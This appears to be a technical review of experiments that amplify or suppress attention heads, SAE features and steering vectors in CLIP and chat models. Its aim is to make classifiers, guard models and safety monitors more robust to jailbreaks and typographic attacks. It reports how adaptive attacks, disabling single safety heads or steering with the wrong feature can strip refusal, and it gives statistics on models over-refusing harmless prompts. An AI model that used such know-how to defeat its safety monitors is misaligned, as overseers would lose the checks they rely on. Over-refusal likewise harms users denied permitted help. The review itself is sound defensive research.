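Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, combined suppression with strengthening and measured each separately. CLIP is a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, such as "a photo of a waterbird". On the Waterbirds dataset, it often judges by the background, so it misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The method, Locate-Then-Correct, has four steps:

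1. For each picture, calculate how much each attention head's term in the residual stream favours one class over the other, and record the head that contributes most.
2. Take only the pictures in which the background contradicts the bird, and compare CLIP's mistakes with its correct answers. Heads that dominate more often in the mistakes probably carry the background cue. Heads that dominate more often in the correct answers probably carry information about the bird.
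3. Suppress the background heads by replacing their outputs with their averages over the dataset.
4. Strengthen the bird heads. GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction u. The method then changes each head's output z to z + u⟨z,u⟩/⟨u,u⟩.

The fraction in the last step is the size of z along u, measured in lengths of u. The edit adds the part of z along u back to z, which doubles that part and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged. For example, it raises the component of a head's output along u from 0.4 to 0.8. This is amplification with α = 2 along one direction at a time, and the same rule applies to every picture.

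The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of CLIP. JTT and Contrastive Adapter are training methods designed to reduce this kind of bias. In this experiment, JTT trains a small classifier on CLIP's representations and repeats the difficult pictures about a hundred times. Contrastive Adapter trains a small additional network.

| Method | Small (ViT-B/16) | Medium (ViT-L/14) | Large (ViT-H/14) |
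|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Suppression only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthening only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Strengthening the whole representation | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |
| Ordinary training of a small classifier | 35.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| JTT | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
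| Contrastive Adapter | 83.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| JTT plus both edits | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

Strengthening alone improved worst-group accuracy by 18 to 28 points, and suppression alone by 7 to 13. The gain from strengthening depended on choosing the right heads, because applying the same operation to the whole representation did not help. The two edits together also raised average accuracy in all three models, so the gain did not come with lower accuracy on the easier pictures.

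This is the best available evidence that strengthening part of a classifier can make it more reliable. It also fits the two-part model, in which amplification helps when a shift makes the rest of the evidence weaker or misleading. In the difficult pictures, the background suggests the wrong class, but the bird heads still respond to the bird.

Contrastive Adapter nevertheless beat the combined edits by 9 to 16 points. Applying the edits to a classifier already trained with JTT gave the highest scores, adding 14 points in the small model but only 3 in the large one. For someone who already has labelled data, this suggests using an edit in addition to training rather than instead of it.

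The method helped less when Yeo and colleagues tested it on CounterAnimal, which shows animals in unusual surroundings and requires a choice among 1,000 classes. They reused the background heads from Waterbirds and adapted the strengthening step to the new classes, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The other editing methods in the comparison lowered accuracy. Still, such a small gain suggests that most of the benefit on Waterbirds was specific to that task.

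Strengthening the wrong heads sharply lowered worst-group accuracy. In one test, the researchers searched for the two groups of heads using all the pictures instead of only those with a contradictory background. In the small model, this search mixed up the groups, so the method strengthened heads that carried the background cue. Worst-group accuracy was 15%, compared with 49.7% with no edit and 73.3% when the correct heads were strengthened. A monitor's developers could make the same mistake if they looked for harm-detecting heads in data where harmful content and violent wording nearly always occur together.

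A second task shows that a smaller gap between groups is not enough evidence of improvement. Yeo and colleagues measured how much CLIP's accuracy at recognising occupations differed between pictures of men and women. In the small model, the gap for the ten most biased occupations was 74.0 points. Strengthening alone reduced it to 18.2 and suppression alone to 43.9, but editing random heads also reduced it, to 30.5. A gap can also shrink because the classifier gets worse on the group it used to handle well.

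### Other ways to suppress a cue in CLIP

SAE features are a finer unit to suppress than whole heads. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) split their training images by whether an unwanted cue was present and set to zero the features that were more active on images with the cue. They chose the selection cut-off on validation data and measured accuracy on separate test data.

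In a task where hair colour interfered with classifying faces as male or female, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best of twelve layers. The accuracies are multiples of 1/180, so this gain appears to be six pictures out of 180. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. The same edit to ordinary neurons had almost no effect. When the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to four points on the validation data, the best results rose to 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for Waterbirds. Much of the possible improvement for the worst group therefore came with lower accuracy for the others.

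The same method worked better against typographic attacks, which put misleading text in a picture. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 of 49,152 features, which raised accuracy on three attack benchmarks from 66%, 63% and 54% to 72%, 67% and 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, a method that trains an extra token to go before the class name, did about as well on the attack benchmarks, scoring 73%, 66% and 83%. The two methods together scored 73%, 67% and 88%, which was clearly better than either alone on the third benchmark.

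Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, traced the connections between components that carry the attack. At each connection, they estimated the direction in which the attack shifts the activations and subtracted it only when it was present. With large text, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text around the edge of the picture, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell more, by about seven points. Editing random circuits of the same size did not produce this effect.

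Circuits found from different samples of the same class overlapped only partly, with a Jaccard index between 0.6 and 0.8. The edit still worked, which supports the idea that a circuit doesn't have to be unique to be useful.

In a further test, Żukowska and colleagues suppressed CLIP's circuits for recognising rifles and revolvers. CLIP became less than half as likely to be misled by danger-related words inserted into captions, while its general image retrieval stayed about as good as before. But the right edit depends on the classifier's purpose, and in an image monitor meant to find weapons, those circuits would be worth keeping.

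### Rewriting one rule, compared with fine-tuning

An older experiment compares a targeted edit with fine-tuning on the same data. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted an image classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. Their method treats one layer as a memory. A concept arrives at the layer as a vector k, the key, and the layer's weights W turn it into another vector v, the value. The researchers changed the weights to W′ so that

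W′k* = v*

where k* is the key for a snowy road and v* is the value for an ordinary one. They limited the change to a simple form that disturbs other concepts as little as possible. The only data they needed was one picture of a police van, with a copy in which they had replaced the road with snow.

The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same picture did not, whether the researchers trained only the edited layer or that layer and all later ones. The edit made the classifier wrong on only three more of the 246 ordinary test pictures that contained snow.

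A larger test used many combinations of objects and textures, such as wheels made of wood. With three examples from one class, the edit often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class used for training, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25%, so neither method could gain by sacrificing general performance.

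The edit must have generalised better because of what it changed the layer to do, rather than because it altered only a small part of the network. Fine-tuning the same layer alone also failed. The edit specified that snow should count as road, whereas the fine-tuned model had only the label "police van" to learn from, which doesn't identify the snow as the relevant feature. A monitor's developers usually have thousands of varied examples, which would give fine-tuning a much better chance.

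Rewriting replaces the model's response to a concept, so it might also help when a guard model fails to react to a veiled request, which amplification cannot fix. It could in principle make the guard treat a veiled request like a plain one, if developers can identify a vector for "veiled request". That may be harder than identifying one for roads or wheels in a picture, because harmful intent has no clear outline in a text.

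### Why researchers suppress more than they strengthen

One practical reason is that anyone who searches for a circuit by ablation has already tried suppressing every candidate. If switching off a head raises accuracy, they have a finished edit, whereas strengthening a head requires further experiments.

Suppression is also easier to get right when a component is misleading. Suppose an attack reverses the circuit's evidence in the two-part model, so that D_C changes from 1 to −0.5. Removing the circuit then raises the monitor's separation from 1.22 to 2.00. Turning the circuit down partway would also help, so the exact amount isn't critical. On ordinary data, however, removing the circuit lowers the separation from 2.45 to 2.00.

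Large increases in strength can also have unpredictable effects. When Joseph and colleagues set individual SAE features in CLIP to a very high value, about 11% of the 12,000 features they tested had a strong and specific effect. One of them made the model answer "dragon" whatever the picture showed. Other features did almost nothing or spread their effect over hundreds or thousands of concepts. The researchers suggest that such extreme values may push the network outside its normal operating range. A monitor with one feature held at such a value might flag everything or become erratic.

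But suppression can only remove misleading evidence. It worked against refusal phrases because the guards had already detected the harmful content, and the phrases were outweighing that evidence. If a request is so well disguised that nothing in the monitor reacts to it, there is no misleading component to remove. If the heads that detect harm react too weakly to change the verdict, strengthening them is the more natural remedy. Researchers have tried that mainly in chat models.

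## Experiments that amplify harm-detection heads in chat models

Chu, Sun and Weng ran the most direct test of amplification so far. In *From Detection to Refusal*, they multiplied the output of harm-related components in six open chat models by 1.5 or 2, without any training. Under attack, the edited models gave about half as many harmful answers. They lost about two points of accuracy on general benchmarks, and five of the six refused more harmless requests. Slightly larger factors made several models collapse. The researchers scored the models' answers, which can improve when a detection signal gets more weight, even if the signal is no more accurate.

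### Detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons

Chu and colleagues applied the attention test described earlier to 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one harmful word. They used the term "detection heads" for the 3% of heads that react most strongly to that word. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that is about 31 heads.

To find the components that turn the detection of a harmful word into a refusal, the researchers estimated a refusal direction in the residual stream and ranked heads by how much they write along it at the last token of the prompt. The top 3% are the refusal heads. The researchers ranked neurons in a similar way, and the top 1% are the safety neurons, which help pass the signal from the detection heads to the refusal heads.

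The search selected fairly stable sets of refusal heads and safety neurons. When the researchers repeated it on random samples containing 80% of the pairs, the average Jaccard index was between 0.79 and 0.97 for refusal heads and between 0.72 and 0.91 for safety neurons, depending on the model. Any two of these samples share most of their prompts, so new prompts would probably give lower figures. The researchers did not run this test on detection heads.

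Chu and colleagues also checked whether the detection heads respond to harm or to anything unusual. In three models, they measured how much these heads contribute to the refusal direction on different kinds of prompt. The average contribution was about three to four times as high for harmful requests as for harmless requests written to look harmful, and lowest for difficult mathematics problems. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the heads as a monitor. But averages don't show how much the scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap, so neither an AUC nor a false-positive rate can be calculated from them. The harmful requests were also undisguised.

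### Do the detection heads trigger refusal?

The researchers tested the connection between detection and refusal with activation patching, swapping only the detection heads' output between a harmful and a neutral prompt. Suppose the refusal heads contribute 1.0 to the refusal direction on the harmful prompt and 0.2 on the neutral one. If inserting the neutral output into the harmful run lowers the refusal heads' contribution to 0.8, the swap closes 25% of the 0.8 gap.

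In five of the six models, this swap accounted for 20% to 35% of the gap. The reverse swap, from the harmful run into the neutral one, accounted for 39% to 71%. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads, but other components must also contribute.

LLaMA3 was the exception. Inserting the neutral output explained only 0.7% of the gap, and the reverse swap explained 18%. Yet doubling only LLaMA3's detection heads raised its share of safe answers under one attack from 72% to 97%. These heads may affect the answer by a route that bypasses the refusal heads. In this model, at least, the patching result poorly predicted whether amplification would work.

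### What doubling the heads did

The edit multiplies the output of the detection and refusal heads by 2 and the output of the safety neurons by 1.5. Chu and colleagues tested each group separately and in combination. They measured the safety rate, the share of responses that Llama Guard labels safe. The table averages their results for the six models under two automated attacks, GCG and ADV-LLM.

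| Components amplified | Safety rate under GCG | Safety rate under ADV-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 9% |
| Detection heads | 66% | 36% |
| Refusal heads | 64% | 29% |
| Safety neurons | 72% | 34% |
| Detection and refusal heads | 75% | 50% |
| All three groups | 86% | 56% |

The second row matters most for monitors because it isolates the detection heads. Its average combines very different results across models. Doubling the detection heads raised LLaMA2's safety rate under ADV-LLM from 10% to 79%, but Qwen2.5's only from 3% to 4%. Combining the groups did not always help. In LLaMA3, adding the safety neurons to the two groups of heads cut the safety rate under ADV-LLM from 89% to 27%. *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, a 2025 workshop paper by the same researchers, reported that amplifying only the heads raised LLaMA3's safety rate under the same attack from 15% to 99%.

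These attack prompts were not aimed at the edited models. In a harder test, the researchers made the edits permanent and ran GCG again on each edited model, so that the attack could adapt. The average safety rate rose from 43% to 71%, a gain of about 27 points, compared with 43 points for all three groups in the table above. An attacker who can optimise against the edited weights therefore recovers a good part of the lost ground. (The paper's abstract gives the gain as 26.5 points, which implies an average of 69.7%. Another of its tables lists Qwen3 at 83% instead of 89%, and that accounts for the difference.)

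Two further attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, were not used to choose the factors. The average safety rate rose from 39% to 57% under PAIR and from 48% to 81% under AutoDAN. Under PAIR, Qwen2.5 improved only from 4% to 20% and Guanaco from 0% to 6%, so both remained easy to attack.

### The cost in accuracy and refusals

The edited models lost an average of 2.0 points on four general benchmarks according to the paper's tables, although the abstract gives 1.7. The average loss was largest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at 2.8 points. The largest single drop was 7.7 points, for Qwen2.5 on a test of everyday physical reasoning. LLaMA2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.6 to 18.4.

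Chu and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate rose in five of the six models, by 16.7 percentage points in Mistral and by 6.5 to 9.8 points in the other four. It fell by 5.2 points in LLaMA2, which had refused 69% of these prompts before the edit. Chu and colleagues describe the changes as marginal and suggest that the edit sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

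The sensitivity measure d′ is a rough check on that suggestion. In the table, a safe answer under the adapted GCG attack counts as a hit, and a refusal of a harmless prompt counts as a false alarm.

| Model | Safe answers under adapted GCG | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 77% → 98% | 39% → 45% | 1.02 → 2.17 |
| LLaMA2 | 53% → 87% | 69% → 64% | −0.43 → 0.76 |
| Mistral | 36% → 62% | 32% → 48% | 0.12 → 0.35 |
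| Guanaco | 10% → 18% | 20% → 26% | −0.43 → −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 30% → 70% | 19% → 28% | 0.36 → 1.11 |
| Qwen3 | 53% → 89% | 26% → 36% | 0.72 → 1.59 |

The estimate rises in all six models, so a general increase in refusals cannot explain the whole improvement, though it explains most of the improvement in Mistral and Guanaco. The calculation is rough because the harmless prompts contained no attack text, and a keyword rule counted the refusals while Llama Guard judged the safe answers.

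The measured effect also depends on the judge. On a blind sample of 100 responses to GCG attacks, a human annotator rated 68% of the original models' answers and 94% of the edited models' answers safe, compared with 63% and 78% for Llama Guard. Both sets of ratings improved with the edit, but Llama Guard classified far fewer of the edited models' answers as safe. On one set of plainly harmful requests, amplifying all three groups lowered Guanaco's safety rate from 63% to 38% according to Llama Guard, but raised it from 39% to 82% according to a rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot".

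### How narrow the useful range is

The paper's most useful results for anyone planning such an edit come from its tests of larger factors. Chu and colleagues tried factors of 2, 3 and 4 on the two groups of heads, without amplifying the neurons. These are the safety rates under GCG when they amplified the top 3% of heads and gave both groups the same factor:

| Model | Unedited | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 4 |
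|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 72% | 99% | 86% | 8% |
| LLaMA2 | 55% | 85% | 5% | 6% |
| Mistral | 40% | 84% | 68% | 8% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 28% | 59% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 27% | 54% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 53% | 94% | 9% | 2% |

At factor 3, three of the models are much less safe than before the edit, but Guanaco does best at this factor, so no single factor suits every model. At factor 4, all six models score 8% or less.

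Raising the detection factor can lower general ability before it lowers safety. With the refusal factor held at 2, raising LLaMA3's detection factor from 2 to 3 increased its safety rate from 99% to 100% but lowered its MMLU score from 63.3 to 57.3, compared with 66.6 for the unedited model. In Qwen3, the same change lowered the MMLU score from 70.3 to 43.5, compared with 72.6 for the unedited model, and the safety rate from 94% to 59%. Someone who tuned the factor only on attacks would have noticed the problem in Qwen3 but not in LLaMA3.

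The number of amplified heads matters as much as the amplification factor. With the top 1% of heads amplified, LLaMA2's safety rate was still 88% at factor 3, and Qwen3's was 99% at factor 4. With the top 5% amplified, both rates were below 10% at factor 3. The effect of amplifying safety neurons varied by model. With the heads' factor fixed at 2, raising the neuron factor from 1.5 to 2.5 reduced LLaMA3's safety rate from 98% to 9%, but the other five models all scored above 80% at the higher factor, including Guanaco, which rose from 40% to 83%.

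The two-part model of a monitor's score predicts a much gentler decline. In that model, the separation can't fall below what the circuit achieves alone, which is 1.41 in the worked example, however large the scale. A drop from 85% to 5% therefore suggests that the edit disrupted the rest of the network, through normalisation or by pushing later layers outside their usual range. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. Llama Guard is strict about the edited models, so it may be labelling some garbled or off-topic text as unsafe. Even so, a model that produces garbled text is useless, and a guard model in that state could give arbitrary verdicts.

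Chu and colleagues explored these factors with the same two attacks they used for their main results, which creates the risk of overfitting described earlier. Using one set of factors for all six models limits that risk, but they chose separately for each model which groups to amplify.

### Comparisons with other defences

The researchers compared their edit with four other defences under GCG, using 100 attack prompts.

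| Defence | Models tested | Safety rate with this defence | Safety rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | LLaMA3 | 100% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | LLaMA3 | 65% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Mistral | 74% | 87% |
| SmoothLLM | Average of three | 97% | 98% |
| Adding the refusal direction | Average of three | 83% | 98% |

Latent adversarial training and Circuit Breakers retrain the model. SmoothLLM leaves the model unchanged but runs it on six altered copies of each prompt, which takes about six times as much compute. A difference of one point on 100 prompts could easily be due to chance, so amplification matched the best training method and SmoothLLM while using less compute.

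The Circuit Breakers result for LLaMA3 is doubtful because the defence appeared to make the model less safe than the undefended version, which scored 84%. A poor configuration or a scoring problem could explain that. The comparisons also leave out refusals of harmless prompts, so they don't show which defence best balances safety against unnecessary refusals. None of the four comparisons is with ordinary fine-tuning on the 51 pairs used to find the heads, which would be the closest equivalent to fine-tuning a monitor on the same data.

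### Would random heads have worked as well?

Chu and colleagues found that removing the selected heads or neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' contribution, while removing random ones as a control hardly affected it. But they report no test in which they doubled random heads, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on having found the right components.

The nearest available control suggests that the choice of heads could matter less for scaling than for removal. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for heads that help a harmful request succeed when it is reworded in the past tense. Switching off those heads reduced the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 points across four models, while switching off random heads reduced it by only one or two. Training scaling factors for the selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the success rate from 42% to 13%. Training them for ten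 random heads instead reduced it to 25%, more than half of that improvement.

Scaling the selected heads also raised refusals on a difficult set of harmless prompts from 29% to 66%, while scaling the random heads raised them to 43%. If resisting the attack counts as a hit and refusing a harmless prompt as a false alarm, d′ is 0.76 for the original model, 0.71 with the selected heads scaled and 0.84 with the random heads scaled. On this rough measure, scaling mostly made the model more likely to refuse, and choosing the heads by circuit analysis did not help it distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

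Park and colleagues' method favours random heads more than Chu and colleagues' does. It learns a separate factor for every number in a head's output, so training can find something useful in almost any head. Doubling a head involves no such training, so doubling a random one might do nothing or cause damage. When Yeo and colleagues applied their two edits to random heads in CLIP, for instance, worst-group accuracy fell well below that of the unedited model.

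In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made models refuse hateful and criminal requests by setting selected neurons' weights to zero. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers did not have this effect, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. However, different selection methods picked largely different neurons and still produced refusals.

### Factors that depend on the input

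A fixed factor treats every prompt alike. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, instead learned a rule that sets each selected head's factor separately for every token. The rule takes the head's query q, the vector that determines which other tokens the head attends to, and computes

α = exp[log 5 · tanh(q·w/√n + b)]

Here q is first rescaled to a standard size, n is its length, and training determines w and b. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the rule multiplies a head's output by an α between 0.2 and 5. Training also determines which 20% of the heads are scaled.

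With 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples, five chat models rejected an average of 96.6% of attacks, up from 71%. The test covered nine types of attack, six of them absent from training. The models still answered 97.7% of ordinary prompts, compared with 99.1% before, and their average MMLU score did not change. They refused 10.1% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about shooting a goal in football, up from 8.6%.

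Obidov and colleagues also tested simpler versions on the same data:

| Version | Attacks rejected | Harmless but harmful-sounding prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Fixed factors, heads selected first | 80.8% | 11.0% |
| Fixed factors, heads selected during training | 82.9% | 11.4% |
| Input-dependent factors, heads selected first | 92.7% | 14.4% |
| Input-dependent factors, heads selected during training | 96.6% | 10.1% |

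Letting the scaling factor vary with the input added about 14 points, far more than any change in how the heads were chosen. Even when every head was scaled with the input-dependent rule, the model rejected 92.3% of attacks. Permanent weight edits like Chu and colleagues' can only apply fixed factors, so they may miss this gain. The expression inside the tanh is a linear function of the model's activations, so the method also adds a small probe to each scaled head that sets the head's scaling factor. Part of the improvement may come from training those probes to recognise attacks.

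The defended models rejected fewer attacks when attackers adapted, but the gain over no defence stayed about the same. They rejected 85.2% of attacks on average under versions of GCG and PAIR aimed at them, compared with 59.2% without a defence. A method that adds a trained vector at a single layer reached 79.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning also rejected about 96% of attacks in the main test, but it is a weak baseline because the fine-tuned models answered only 25% of ordinary prompts and four of the five scored at chance level on MMLU.

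### Relying on a few heads

Amplification makes a model depend more on components that are already a weak point. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled one head in Llama-2-7b-chat, and the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 4% to 64%. Chu and colleagues found that removing the top 1% of their circuit in LLaMA3 cut the safety rate under GCG from 75% to 2%. An attack that suppresses these heads would therefore also defeat the amplification.

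Zhou and colleagues did more damage by making a safety head spread its attention evenly over the prompt than by shrinking the head's output. So what a safety head attends to may matter more than the size of its output, and amplification changes only the size. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes the opposite approach of training the model to spread safety across more heads. Models trained this way were more robust to having heads disabled.

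### Better refusal without better detection

A chat model refuses when the evidence of harm outweighs whatever pushes it to comply. An attack can make the model comply without hiding the harm, and amplifying the detection heads can restore the refusal even if the detection signal becomes no more accurate. In the two-part model, a monitor that reads only the circuit has a separation of D_C/√v_C for any value of a. Doubling the circuit's output doubles both the gap between harmful and harmless prompts and the spread, so the monitor would need a new threshold but would separate the prompts no better.

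Refusal rates are an unreliable measure of detection. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. A model can also comply with a request that it represents as harmful, and Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how often a usable signal survives when refusal fails. Without editing or training the model, they selected components whose activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts and combined the strongest responses into a single score. They compared this score with the model's own refusals on ten datasets, each half harmful and half harmless, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

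| Model | Detection from refusals | Detection from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |

The guard model WildGuard scored 0.880. In every model tested, the activations gave a better overall score than the refusals, although on one set of adversarial prompts Llama-2-7B's refusals scored 0.832 and its activations 0.797. F1 on balanced data is a weak guide to performance at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* also reports a pattern in earlier layers that often persists when GCG suppresses refusal, and uses it to detect several kinds of attack at a fixed threshold.

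A developer with access to a chat model's activations can therefore read the detection signal directly, which is simpler than amplifying the detection heads and doesn't change the model's answers. Amplification makes more sense inside a guard model, where other evidence, such as the refusal phrases that misled WildGuard, can outweigh the detection signal before the model gives its verdict.

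## Steering-vector studies

A steering vector can make a chat model refuse far more harmful requests. But in experiments that strengthen a single refusal feature, the model rarely gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it often gets worse. Research from 2026 also found that a direction that detects a concept almost perfectly can push the model away from that concept, which makes it harder to choose what to amplify. The best results come from methods that adjust many carefully chosen features, or that steer only after a separate check has flagged the prompt.

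### One refusal feature held at a high value

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran an early experiment that several later papers build on. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. They then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates from this list to a high value on 250 WildGuard prompts and picked the one that raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently. In the main tests, they clamped that feature at 10 or 12.

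The study compared steering with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, and with a method that makes 64 attention heads attend more to that prompt. The table shows WildGuard refusal rates and MMLU scores. In the last two columns, refusing an unsafe prompt counts as a detection and refusing a safe one counts as a false positive.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | Detections minus false positives | d′ |
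|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 52 points | 1.76 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 50 points | 1.56 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 28 points | 1.28 |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 51 points | 1.42 |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 35 points | 1.22 |

Clamping the feature to 10 added 32 points to the detection rate and 35 points to the false-positive rate. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added only 5 more points to the detection rate but another 28 to the false-positive rate. Lowering the monitor's threshold produces the same pattern, because the monitor first flags many unsafe prompts and then, once few of those remain, flags mostly safe ones.

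By a rough estimate from the bell-curve model behind d′, steering did slightly worse than lowering the unsteered model's refusal threshold would have. The clamped model refused 90.7% of unsafe prompts when it refused 40.6% of safe ones. If the unsteered model's threshold could be lowered until it refused the same share of safe prompts, it should refuse about 94% of unsafe ones. At a false-positive rate of 68.4%, the clamped model refused 96.0% of unsafe prompts, and the estimate for the unsteered model is about 99%.

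The estimate assumes that evidence of harm has the same spread for safe and unsafe prompts. The experiment gives only one pair of rates per setting, and many different curves pass through a single point. Settling the matter would require giving each prompt a score, such as the probability that the answer begins with a refusal, and varying the cut-off for both the steered and the unsteered model. None of the settings comes close to a false-positive rate of 1%, so the results provide little information about the range in which a monitor has to work.

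Subtracting one rate from the other can also mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, its refusal rate on WildGuard rose from 59.8% to 80.0% for unsafe prompts and from 3.1% to 11.9% for safe ones. Discrimination, measured by d′, fell from 2.12 to 2.02, even though the difference between the two rates grew from 57 to 68 points. The unsteered model refused so few safe prompts that a lower threshold for refusing would have widened the difference by itself.

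O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so a shift in the refusal threshold cannot explain the fall in MMLU. The steered model answered more questions wrongly, and it chose option C far more often than any other. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.5% to 35.6% at the higher setting. A guard model also chooses between a few fixed answers, as MMLU requires, so a similar edit might make it consistently favor one label.

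The system prompt did almost no damage of this kind. It also reduced the success rate of Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, from 56% to 29%, while the stronger clamp reduced it to 33%. But on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the system prompt raised false refusals from 22% to 55%, while clamping to 10 raised them to 36%.

To test whether strengthening refusal in particular caused the damage, the researchers amplified an unrelated feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Benchmark accuracy fell by as much or more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come at least partly from forcing any feature to a high constant value, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

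### Checking against a random feature

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the exercise on two Qwen3 models and included a random feature as a control. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream at every token except the first and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". They wanted the model to refuse every request, harmful or not, so they did not treat false refusals as failures, but their figures still show how a refusal feature affects the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

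| Model and test set | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% | 1.95 → 2.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% | 1.08 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 41.7% → 66.7% | 0.9% → 10.6% | 2.16 → 1.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% | 2.33 → 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% | 1.47 → 0.63 |
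| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% | 3.12 → 2.04 |

In five of the six rows, d′ falls clearly. In the remaining row it hardly changes.

The random feature had the opposite effect on refusals. On the mixed set, the share of unsafe prompts that Qwen3-4B refused dropped from 76.0% to 1.2%. Strong steering with the wrong feature can therefore remove a safety behaviour almost entirely. Counting phrases does not distinguish compliance from nonsense, but He and colleagues describe the effect as indiscriminate disruption.

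### When a good detector pushes the wrong way

An obvious way to choose which components to amplify is to rank them by how well they detect harm. Inference-time intervention, a widely used steering method, similarly finds the attention heads whose outputs best separate texts that show a concept from texts that don't, then steers all of them towards the concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) shows that some of these heads work against the intended change.

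For each head, they calculate a steering vector μ by the usual subtraction of averages, applied to the head's output. To use μ as a detector, they project the head's output a onto it, which gives the score ⟨a, μ⟩. To use it for steering, they replace a with a + αμ. They call μ an inverted steering vector if it meets these conditions:

- The score separates the two kinds of text well, with higher scores for texts that show the concept.
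- Adding μ makes the concept much weaker in the model's answers, and subtracting μ makes it stronger.
- The effect changes steadily as α increases, over the range in which the model still gives usable answers.

One steering vector, for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, has an AUC of 0.97 as a detector. Yet each increase in steering strength (α) made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less (rank correlation between α and the wealth-seeking score: −1).

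Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors, which work backwards on average, in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts, including refusal. They picked the three strongest in each combination on validation data and measured them again on test data. This shows that the effect is real and repeatable, but not what share of good detectors is inverted. Reversing an inverted vector's sign can make it useful. An earlier finding concerned a different problem, in which a vector that works on average can backfire on a minority of inputs.

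The paper does not establish why this happens. The head may detect the concept and then write a correction against it, much as two heads in GPT-2 small's name-finding circuit work against the favoured answer. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes steering failures in general to sharp curvature, meaning directions in which a small shift changes the model's loss abruptly. It finds that some of these directions reverse safety-trained behaviour, even without any search for an attack.

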